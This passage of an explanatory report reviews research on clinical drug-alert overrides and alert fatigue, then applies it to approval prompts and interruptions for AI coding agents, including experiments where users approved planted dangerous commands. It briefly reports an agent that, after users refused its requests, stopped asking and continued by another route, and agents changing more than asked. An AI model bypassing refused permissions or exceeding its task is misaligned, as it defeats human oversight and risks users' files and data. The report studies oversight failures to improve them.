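In the second row, clinicians respond to the remaining 400 alerts as before, but the override rate is 12 points lower. In the third row, they accept a quarter fewer alerts, and the rate still falls. Deleting the rule may be worthwhile anyway, because it saves clinicians 600 interruptions a week. But if a few of those 600 alerts were warranted, the hospital also loses the chance that a clinician would have heeded one.

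Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing responses to the same alerts before and after the change. Better still, they can count the dangerous orders that reach patients, including those that no longer trigger an alert.

### Which alerts experts would switch off

Deleting alerts is hard because the people who complain about them disagree about which ones to delete. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) examined one month of overrides at a Dutch hospital, including 1,963 overrides of interaction alerts. Just 24 of the 86 different interaction alerts accounted for 72% of these overrides. The researchers showed the 24 alerts to 18 physicians and six pharmacists and asked which ones the hospital could safely turn off for everyone.

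Most respondents wanted fewer alerts, but they did not unanimously agree to drop any of the 24 alerts. Thirteen of the 24 respondents (54%) supported dropping the most commonly chosen alert. Opinions differed both between and within specialties.

One cause was that wards monitor patients differently. An alert that recommends a blood test is redundant on a ward that already does the test every morning, but may be useful on a surgical ward that doesn't. Another was that respondents often wanted to drop an alert because they already knew about the interaction, but a new doctor may not know about it.

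According to *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs and colleagues suggested adapting alerts to a doctor's experience but warned against turning them off for experts, who also make mistakes when distracted. The article also cites a study by Sittig and colleagues that found no sign that experience affected whether users accepted or ignored decision support.

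The alerts that clinicians overrode most often were also the ones more respondents wanted to turn off. This gives some support for using override rates to choose which alerts to consider deleting. However, van der Sijs and colleagues questioned whether several of the respondents' reasons were safe, and a doctor may want to remove an alert simply because it appears often.

### A hospital that switched off three-quarters of its interaction alerts

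In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing all drug interaction alerts that its database rated "intermediate", rather than judging alerts one by one. It kept those rated "severe". *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The hospital expected the change to remove about 75% of its interaction alerts, and hoped staff would accept more of the remaining alerts, including those of other types.

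The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, a relative increase of 40%. But because there were far fewer alerts, the number of orders that staff cancelled in response fell from roughly 3,300 to 2,900.

Some orders triggered several alerts in one window, so the researchers separately analysed orders with a single alert, where they could tell which alert the clinician had answered.

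| Alert type | Before: alerts | Before: accepted | After: alerts | After: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |
| Other past adverse reaction | 104 | 23 (22.1%) | 208 | 56 (26.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this may be only because the alerts that were removed were ones staff rarely accepted. Suppose staff had seen the same 4,461 severe alerts in the first period and accepted the same 175. They would then have accepted 223 of the other 14,756 alerts, or 1.5%. Removing the other alerts would raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% even if staff responded to severe alerts just as before. The researchers couldn't check this because the earlier data did not separate severe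 from intermediate alerts, and they acknowledge that the true effect could be zero.

The other alert types are a better test of whether seeing fewer interaction alerts restored clinicians' attention, because the hospital did not change their rules. If it had, clinicians should have accepted more of these other alerts. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Acceptance of adverse-reaction alerts rose, but the increase could easily be chance.

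This is weak evidence against the idea that attention recovers quickly once noise is removed. Much of the noise remained, since duplicate warnings made up 77% of the single alerts after the change. Five months may also be too short to break a habit, especially when the remaining alerts look identical to the old ones. Two earlier studies that the researchers cite also reduced alerts and found no change in the share that clinicians accepted.

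### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can instead keep its alerts and make the serious ones stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, with a hard stop for the most severe, and the other displayed them all the same way. The study covered 71,350 inpatient alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

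| | Ranked by severity | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate reflects only the hard stop. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because clinicians could override them at both centers. Clinicians accepted these alerts nearly three times as often at the center where the software ranked them. The overall acceptance rates match those for moderately severe alerts, so the hard stops probably contributed little to the overall difference between the centers.

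Both centers used the same checking service, so bad rules can't easily explain this gap. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the results, suggests that clinicians at the ranked center had less alert fatigue because they received fewer interruptive alerts. That is plausible, but the centers also differed in staff, patients and ordering software. There are no figures from before the ranked center introduced its system, so its clinicians may always have accepted more alerts. The study also did not assess how many of the accepted alerts were warranted.

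Clinicians at the unranked center accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and 10% of the moderate ones, although the software displayed both the same way. They must have been reading at least some of the alerts, but they still overrode about two-thirds of the most severe.

Severity ratings made much less difference in a study of outpatient prescribing that American Medical News (2009) summarized. Doctors overrode 89.6% of high-severity alerts, 92.7% of moderate ones and 92.9% of low ones. But the system rated 63% of alerts (143,943 of about 230,000) as high severity, so the rating couldn't help doctors pick out the few that mattered.

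### A near-hard stop that worked too well

Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested making a dangerous alert harder to override, as the ranked center did with its hard stops, in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. They chose the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

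The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians in the second group received the usual warning about the combination from a pharmacist. A "desired response" meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

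Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the second group's rate, the first group would have given about 85 fewer desired responses.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that giving other patients the usual arrangement would be unethical.

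The alert concerned a real hazard, but some patients, including some with HIV, needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals were still receiving the combination after the trial. A doctor who gave up on a necessary antibiotic counted as a success on the trial's main measure. The researchers found the four delays only because they were also watching for side effects.

The trial shows that hospitals can change what clinicians do without improving either the alert or the clinician's judgement. Inconvenience deters both warranted and unwarranted overrides. Clinicians still overrode 83 of the 194 near-hard stops, much as physicians at the Japanese hospital with daily passwords overrode most of their alerts. Many of the clinicians in the trial presumably had a good reason, but the trial's main measure can't show how many.

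### Alerts chosen for intensive care

A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The trial counted the dangerous combinations that patients received. It was part of Bakker's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, which reports that 40% of the interactions assessed were not clinically relevant in that setting. Intensive care staff monitor patients continuously, so they can manage many interactions that are risky elsewhere.

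The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts in the control group and the units switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Researchers can compare each unit before and after its switch, and use the units that haven't yet switched to check whether practice is changing for other reasons.

The analysis covered 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. For every 1,000 drug administrations, patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations under the new system and 35.6 without it, a reduction of 26%. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), so much of the raw difference probably came from something other than the alerts.

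This is some of the best evidence that well-chosen alerts change practice. The measure was what patients were given, so clinicians could not have produced the result just by clicking a different button. Bakker also reports better monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care.

The result is less clear as a test of fatigue because the overall 12% figure combines two different comparisons. Only five of the nine units already had interaction alerts, and in those the trial replaced a broad set of alerts with a narrow one. The other four had none before the trial, so a reduction there would show that having alerts is better than having none, but not that fewer alerts are better than many.

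The main measure also left out the combinations that the new system no longer warned about. If patients received more of these and some were injured, the count of high-risk combinations would not show it. The trial's registration, as listed by MedPath, does include adverse drug events and the override rate among the secondary measures.

### Replacing an interruptive alert with a passive one

Some hospitals have removed an interruptive alert and built its advice into the order instead. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes how the University of Rochester Medical Center did this with a COVID-19 alert. The alert appeared when staff opened the chart of a patient with possible symptoms, and prompted them to order infection precautions. It was the health system's most frequent interruptive alert, with a median of 8,206 a week, yet only 23% of admitted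 patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered.

The team made three changes, with very different results. In October 2022 it added a button for staff who were not caring for the patient. Alerts increased, probably because the button closed the alert but didn't stop it from reappearing the next time the same person opened the chart.

In February 2023 the team required two symptoms instead of one for an alert. This reduced the number of alerts, but the share of patients with the right precautions also fell, from 23% to 14%, a decline that tracking alert numbers alone would have missed.

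In its third change, in March 2023, the hospital switched off the alert in its emergency, inpatient and urgent care areas and added a panel to the order for a COVID-19 test. If a doctor ordering the test marked the patient as symptomatic, the software added the precautions automatically. Weekly alerts fell to 1,449, and the share of patients with the right precautions rose to 61%. On average, staff had previously ordered precautions 19.7 minutes after the test, and now ordered them slightly before it.

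The panel appeared when the doctor was already thinking about COVID-19, and the doctor did not have to remember to do anything else. Its success therefore shows that software can handle some tasks without relying on clinicians' attention, at least where the correct action is nearly always the same. It doesn't show that clinicians became more attentive. A mistaken default matters less when it adds precautions than when it cancels a drug, which could do harm.

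The study compared results over time at one health system, so changes in the pandemic or in testing habits could have contributed. But the precautions fell after the second change and rose immediately after the third, which makes a gradual outside cause less likely. The researchers did not measure whether fewer people caught COVID-19 in the hospital.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also change who receives an alert. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017 to find which designs prescribers accepted most often. They excluded hard stops to see how prescribers respond when free to choose.

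The main comparison covered 22 studies that checked patients' charts for changes as well as counting clicks. Prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice from pop-up windows that interrupted them, and 61.6% of the advice delivered in other ways. Ranking alerts by severity, requiring an override reason and offering shortcuts for common corrections did not appear to raise acceptance. Only matching alerts to professional roles appeared to raise it, mainly by sending some alerts to a pharmacist who could then advise the prescriber.

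The evidence for Hussain and colleagues' conclusion about pharmacists is thin. Only seven of the 22 studies tested an alternative to pop-ups, and only four of those involved pharmacists. The four concerned matters such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, on which doctors often consult pharmacists anyway. The researchers compared the results visually because there were too few studies for a more detailed analysis.

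They offer three explanations. Prescribers may respond better to a polite pharmacist than to a window with large red capitals. They may think more clearly if someone else handles the details of checking drugs. Or pharmacists may filter out irrelevant alerts before they reach prescribers.

The third explanation supports the view that the alerts are at fault, and it also affects how to interpret acceptance rates. If a pharmacist discards nine irrelevant alerts and phones a doctor about the tenth, the doctor may accept all of the pharmacist's advice even though most of the alerts were wrong. In Leuven, for example, doctors accepted most of the pharmacists' recommendations, but the pharmacists objected to very few of the overrides they reviewed. A phone call is also harder to ignore than an on-screen alert, so the high acceptance rate is equally consistent with doctors not paying attention to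 alerts.

When hospitals send alerts to pharmacists, the pharmacists still have to read them, and they can miss warnings too, as one did in the 39-fold overdose at UCSF.

Hussain and colleagues also found that the method of measurement can make a new design look better than it is. Three studies had measured acceptance both by clicks in the alert window and by later changes in the chart. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by chart changes in the first study, 40% and 66% in the second, and 18% and 47% in the third. A passive alert has no button to click, so researchers have to measure acceptance from the chart. If they compare it with a pop-up measured by clicks, the passive alert could appear nearly twice as effective even if prescribers responded to both in the same way.

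### Filters that learn from past data

Writing better rules by hand is slow, so researchers have also looked for ways to use hospital data to choose which alerts to show. In *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021) explored this approach with past records of patients taking vitamin K antagonists, a group of blood thinners that includes warfarin. Such records can help identify which drug combinations tend to precede harm, but not how clinicians would respond to a filtered set of alerts.

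Overrides are the easiest thing to train a filter to predict, because every hospital has plenty of examples, but a filter trained this way would copy clinicians' mistakes. At the hypothetical Hospital B described earlier, a filter that perfectly predicted doctors' responses would hide 9,140 of 10,000 alerts, including 3,440 warranted ones. The override rate would drop to zero, but the hospital would lose most of the warnings its patients needed.

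Training a filter to predict injuries avoids this problem but creates others. Injuries are rare, so even a large hospital has few examples of injuries from any one drug interaction. Doctors also monitor the patients they consider most at risk or adjust their treatment, which can make a dangerous combination look safe in the data.

An evaluation that reports only how many alerts a filter removes can't reveal either problem. Chou and colleagues' test of handwritten decision trees on old data has the same limitation. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* cites a study of alerts about drugs that lengthen the QT interval, which did look for missed hazards. Alerts limited to the most obvious of these drugs would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and would have been no more likely to be correct than the full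 set.

### Whether alerts improve prescribing

Clinicians can override most alerts and still prescribe more safely than they would without alerts. An alert with a 90% override rate changes one order in ten, and may prompt precautions in some of the other nine. Researchers have to compare clinicians who receive alerts with clinicians who don't to measure that benefit.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 such studies and found that 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing. The share was lower among randomized trials (eight of 13) than among other designs (50 of 56). The reviewers could separate the effects of different alert types in 43 of the studies.

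| Alert type | Studies reporting better prescribing |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 4 of 4 |
| Preferred drug | 8 of 9 |
| Dose outside the permitted range | 6 of 7 |
| Dose adjustment | 5 of 6 |
| Drug and laboratory result | 9 of 11 |
| Drug that needs an accompanying order | 3 of 4 |
| Drug-drug interaction | 5 of 10 |
| Drug unsuitable for a patient's condition | 4 of 8 |

Drug interaction alerts, the subject of much of the research on overrides, were among the least effective. Alerts about doses and laboratory results did better, perhaps because they usually propose a specific correction, such as a lower dose.

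Counting favourable studies is crude because a small, weak study counts as much as a large, careful one. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. Only two of the 13 randomized trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the other 56 studies allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish results for alerts that failed. An earlier review, from 2017, found benefits in only 53% of studies.

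### Whether alerts help patients

Far fewer studies have measured what happened to patients. In the same review, seven of these studies reported a benefit, out of ten according to the abstract or 11 according to the main text. The benefits included fewer falls, less kidney damage and shorter hospital stays. Only two of the seven were randomized trials, one of them the Dutch intensive care trial. One of the seven found a shorter QTc interval, which is a sign of lower risk but not an outcome a patient would notice.

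Strom's trial and one other study recorded unwanted effects. In the other study, surgical infections increased after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, although the researchers considered the infection rate acceptable.

Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, used stricter criteria, including only randomized trials and prospective studies with a control group that tested interaction alerts. Their search covered 1990 to the end of 2024 and found eight studies, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients in total.

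| Outcome | Odds ratio, alerts versus no alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Harm from the targeted interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with alerts. Clinicians who received alerts changed their prescribing more often, though the interval only just excludes no effect. The best estimate for harm is 14% lower odds with alerts, but the results are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths were very rare in both groups (0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without), so a difference this large could be due to chance.

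Holbrook and colleagues conclude that interaction alerts have no major proven benefit for patients and need to improve. That is a fair reading, but the studies don't rule out a useful benefit. If interactions harm 1% of patients and alerts lower the odds of harm by 14%, a trial would need about 74,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All eight studies together had fewer than a third of that number. A trial would need even more patients if it randomized whole clinics or wards, as five of the seven trials did.

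## Reading approval and interruption rates for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on a person's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask permission before they act, and people grant almost all of these requests. The dispute about override rates therefore applies to these approvals too. People may approve because the actions are safe, or because they have stopped reading the requests.

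### How approval prompts and interruptions compare with alerts

An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take an action. Approving it resembles overriding an alert, because the work goes ahead unchanged, while refusing it resembles accepting an alert. An interruption occurs when a person stops the agent while it is working, without a prompt. Similarly, a pharmacist might notice a wrong dose without an alert and phone the doctor.

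High approval rates and low interruption rates are ambiguous in the same way as high override rates. The formula for override rates also works for approvals if we substitute dangerous actions for warranted alerts.

| What the log shows | If people are paying attention | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| High override rate | Most alerts don't matter for the patient | Clinicians dismiss alerts unread |
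| High approval rate | Most proposed actions are acceptable | Users approve prompts unread |
| Low interruption rate | The agent seldom goes wrong | Nobody is watching the agent |

Approving an AI agent's action without reading the prompt could be more dangerous than dismissing a clinical alert unread. A trained clinician who dismisses an alert has at least thought about the prescription. An agent chooses its own action, so if the user doesn't read the prompt, no person has considered the action.

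Even a poor clinical alert rule is designed to detect hazards, but an agent may ask permission for every action of a certain kind, including harmless ones. An attentive user could therefore have good reason to approve nearly everything.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives large-scale figures on real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In each turn, the user gives an instruction and the agent acts until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Users can also switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking for permission.

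People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is fair evidence for this view, because users who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

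Anthropic acknowledges two of the other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

Interruptions could also rise because they replace refusals. Someone who has switched off approval prompts can no longer refuse one, so they can object during a turn only by interrupting. The interruption rate would then rise even if people objected no more often than before.

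The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The most experienced group therefore excludes occasional users, however attentive they are.

A rate per turn also depends on how many actions the agent takes in each turn. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each instruction sets off about five actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. If new and experienced users differed by that much, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions even though they rose from 5% to 9% of turns. This is only an illustration, because the expertise study rated people's knowledge of the task rather than their time with Claude Code.

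The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the February figures differently, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Either description is defensible, since the increase is four percentage points, or 80% in relative terms.

Anthropic's own employees showed the opposite trend. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this decline as a sign that the agent improved and needed less intervention, but it interprets the rise in interruptions among users in general as a sign of attention. Both interpretations could be right, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish either.

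### What interruptions are for

People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer them rather than to prevent harm. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of these categories is specifically about danger, though some corrections may have prevented harm.

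In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use programming agents. The reasons they chose for intervening included that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had changed more than they asked (51%), or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). A team could therefore interrupt its agents often and still miss most dangerous actions.

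The word "interruption" can also mean the agent's own pauses. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer "between interruptions" under a new default setting, in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts. It attributes the change to sessions pausing less often. These interruptions are evidently times when the agent stopped to ask, so the figure doesn't mean that people became nine times less likely to stop the agent themselves.

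### Why users approve actions but reject plans

According to newer figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. However, the rejected plans show that users don't approve everything. Similarly, prescribers who override most drug interaction alerts accepted most of the rare alerts based on patients' genes.

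The gap between 3% and 39% reflects more than attention. A user may reject a harmless plan to ask for a different approach. People also have more opinions about plans than about how to carry them out. In its study of expertise, Anthropic found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it.

Rejecting plans could also contribute to the high approval rate for actions. If a user rejects a bad plan, they never see approval prompts for the bad actions in it. The remaining actions belong to a plan the user has already accepted, so approving nearly all of them may be reasonable.

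Some prompts are too unclear to judge, which supports the view that the prompts themselves are at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often users approve unclear prompts without damage.

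### Which actions an approval rate counts

The 97% covers only actions that users were asked about. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and the user's rules approve 800 of them in advance. The user sees prompts for the other 200 and refuses six. The approval rate is 97% per prompt, but 99.4% of the proposed actions go ahead. If the user then adds a rule that approves another 100 harmless actions, the approval rate per prompt drops to 94%, although the agent does the same things. A published approval rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the number of actions that went ahead without a prompt.

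An overall approval rate can hide large differences between types of action. If 20 of 1,000 prompts are about deleting files, and users refuse half of those and approve everything else, the overall approval rate is 99%, but the rate for deletions is 50%.

Developers say they review some agent actions more closely than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of developers said they often approve access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

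A logged refusal doesn't always prevent the result the user was worried about. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Similarly, doctors in Seoul placed cancelled prescriptions again.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The later rate of 97% could be higher because users became less careful, because the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or because the product required approval for different actions.

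### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic's August figures include results from an experiment that directly measured how often people miss a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

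Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked a dangerous command and the rest approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, because the right answer was known. The decline also fits the idea that repetition reduces attention. Ancker and colleagues similarly found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more. But fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers would still have approved the command if all of them had done as well as those who saw it early.

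Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command, so there is another possible explanation for the decline. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them might have reached 50 prompts sooner than careful testers. The group that saw the command late would then have included more people who were careless from the start.

The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that a test environment was safe, and several practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. People protecting a company's customer records might do much better than 13.6%. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

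Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the result to support replacing most prompts with its automated check. It therefore had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a response also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

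### How little the approval rate reveals

Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions. The user also refuses 20 harmless actions for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach.

| User | Dangerous actions refused | Other actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every dangerous action | 10 | 20 | 97.0% |
| Refuses 13.6% of dangerous actions | 1.4 | 20 | 97.9% |
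| Refuses no dangerous actions | 0 | 20 | 98.0% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who misses most dangers differ by less than one percentage point. If the second reviewer refused about 29 harmless actions instead of 20, both would approve 97.0%. Anthropic's figure of 97% could therefore come from users who review actions very carefully or from users who barely review them.

If only one of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the perfect reviewer would approve 97.9% and the user who never refuses a dangerous action would approve 98.0%. As agents become safer, the approval rate becomes even less useful for checking whether anyone would notice a dangerous action.

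### What developers say about their own care

Hospitals found many override reasons uninformative, and developers' accounts of how they review prompts deserve similar caution. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In Anthropic's experiment, about one tester in seven blocked the dangerous command. The groups and settings differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how careful they are.

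Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve each of seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the rest). The finished code may not show that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password, so reviewing it carefully can't fully make up for approving actions without close review.

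Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The survey also bears on Anthropic's explanation of its February figures. In it, 57% of developers said they monitor the agent's output and step in when needed. But those who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the developers who monitor their agents are the same ones who skip the prompts, so the results neither confirm nor rule out Anthropic's explanation.

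These surveys measure what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible, as dismissing a familiar alert sometimes is. The developers were volunteers, and Wu's team discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey too fast.

Salerno and colleagues warn software companies not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may approve actions when they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that learned from such approvals would stop asking users about the actions they no longer check, much as an alert filter trained on overrides would copy clinicians' mistakes.

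### Counting missed errors directly

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that also used known right answers. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

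Participants in the first group had to approve every action. In the second group, an AI model approved eight of the required actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the task. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Prompts for excessive actions that people approved |
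|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants in the first group completed 94.1% of the required actions, so they weren't blocking actions that exceeded the task by refusing everything. They approved about 73% of all prompts. If only one action in 100 had exceeded the task, the same habits would have given an approval rate of about 94%, so people can look much less discriminating simply because they see fewer bad proposals.

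The second group's results are some evidence that fewer, better-chosen prompts don't automatically restore attention. Seven of its ten prompts were for excessive actions, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, yet its participants approved slightly more of the excessive actions. The groups had only 34 and 44 people and the session lasted about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show what months of better prompts would do.

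Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fatigue from too many prompts is unlikely to explain this, because they saw far fewer prompts than the first group. But the comparison is imperfect, because they saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask".

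Participants' earlier opinions did not reliably predict what they did. Before the task, some had said the assistant should never take particular actions. Yan found that the assistant later asked to take one of these actions 56 times, and participants approved 24 of those requests. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, even though the third group let the most through.

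The results also depend heavily on the type of action. When every action needed approval, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, this group's approval rate for excessive actions would fall from 40% to 32%. Yan counted the call as excessive because nobody had requested it, but many participants may have been glad of it. Deciding what counts as a missed error takes judgement, as it did for the Boston teams that disagreed about interaction alerts.

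### Why activity and confidence are poor substitutes

People may also check an agent's work and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a programming agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

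In 79% of the 71 cases where they failed, the programmers rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. In 65 of the cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check itself. In five cases, a programmer's own test exposed the defect, but the programmer didn't realize what the result meant.

Programmers who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The programmers may have been reading and thinking during these pauses. A log that counts clicks, messages or interruptions would record nothing during that time and could make the most careful reviewers look inactive.

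Making an agent's work easier to inspect doesn't necessarily help people judge it more accurately. In the last of three experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Measuring only speed or satisfaction would have made the display seem successful.

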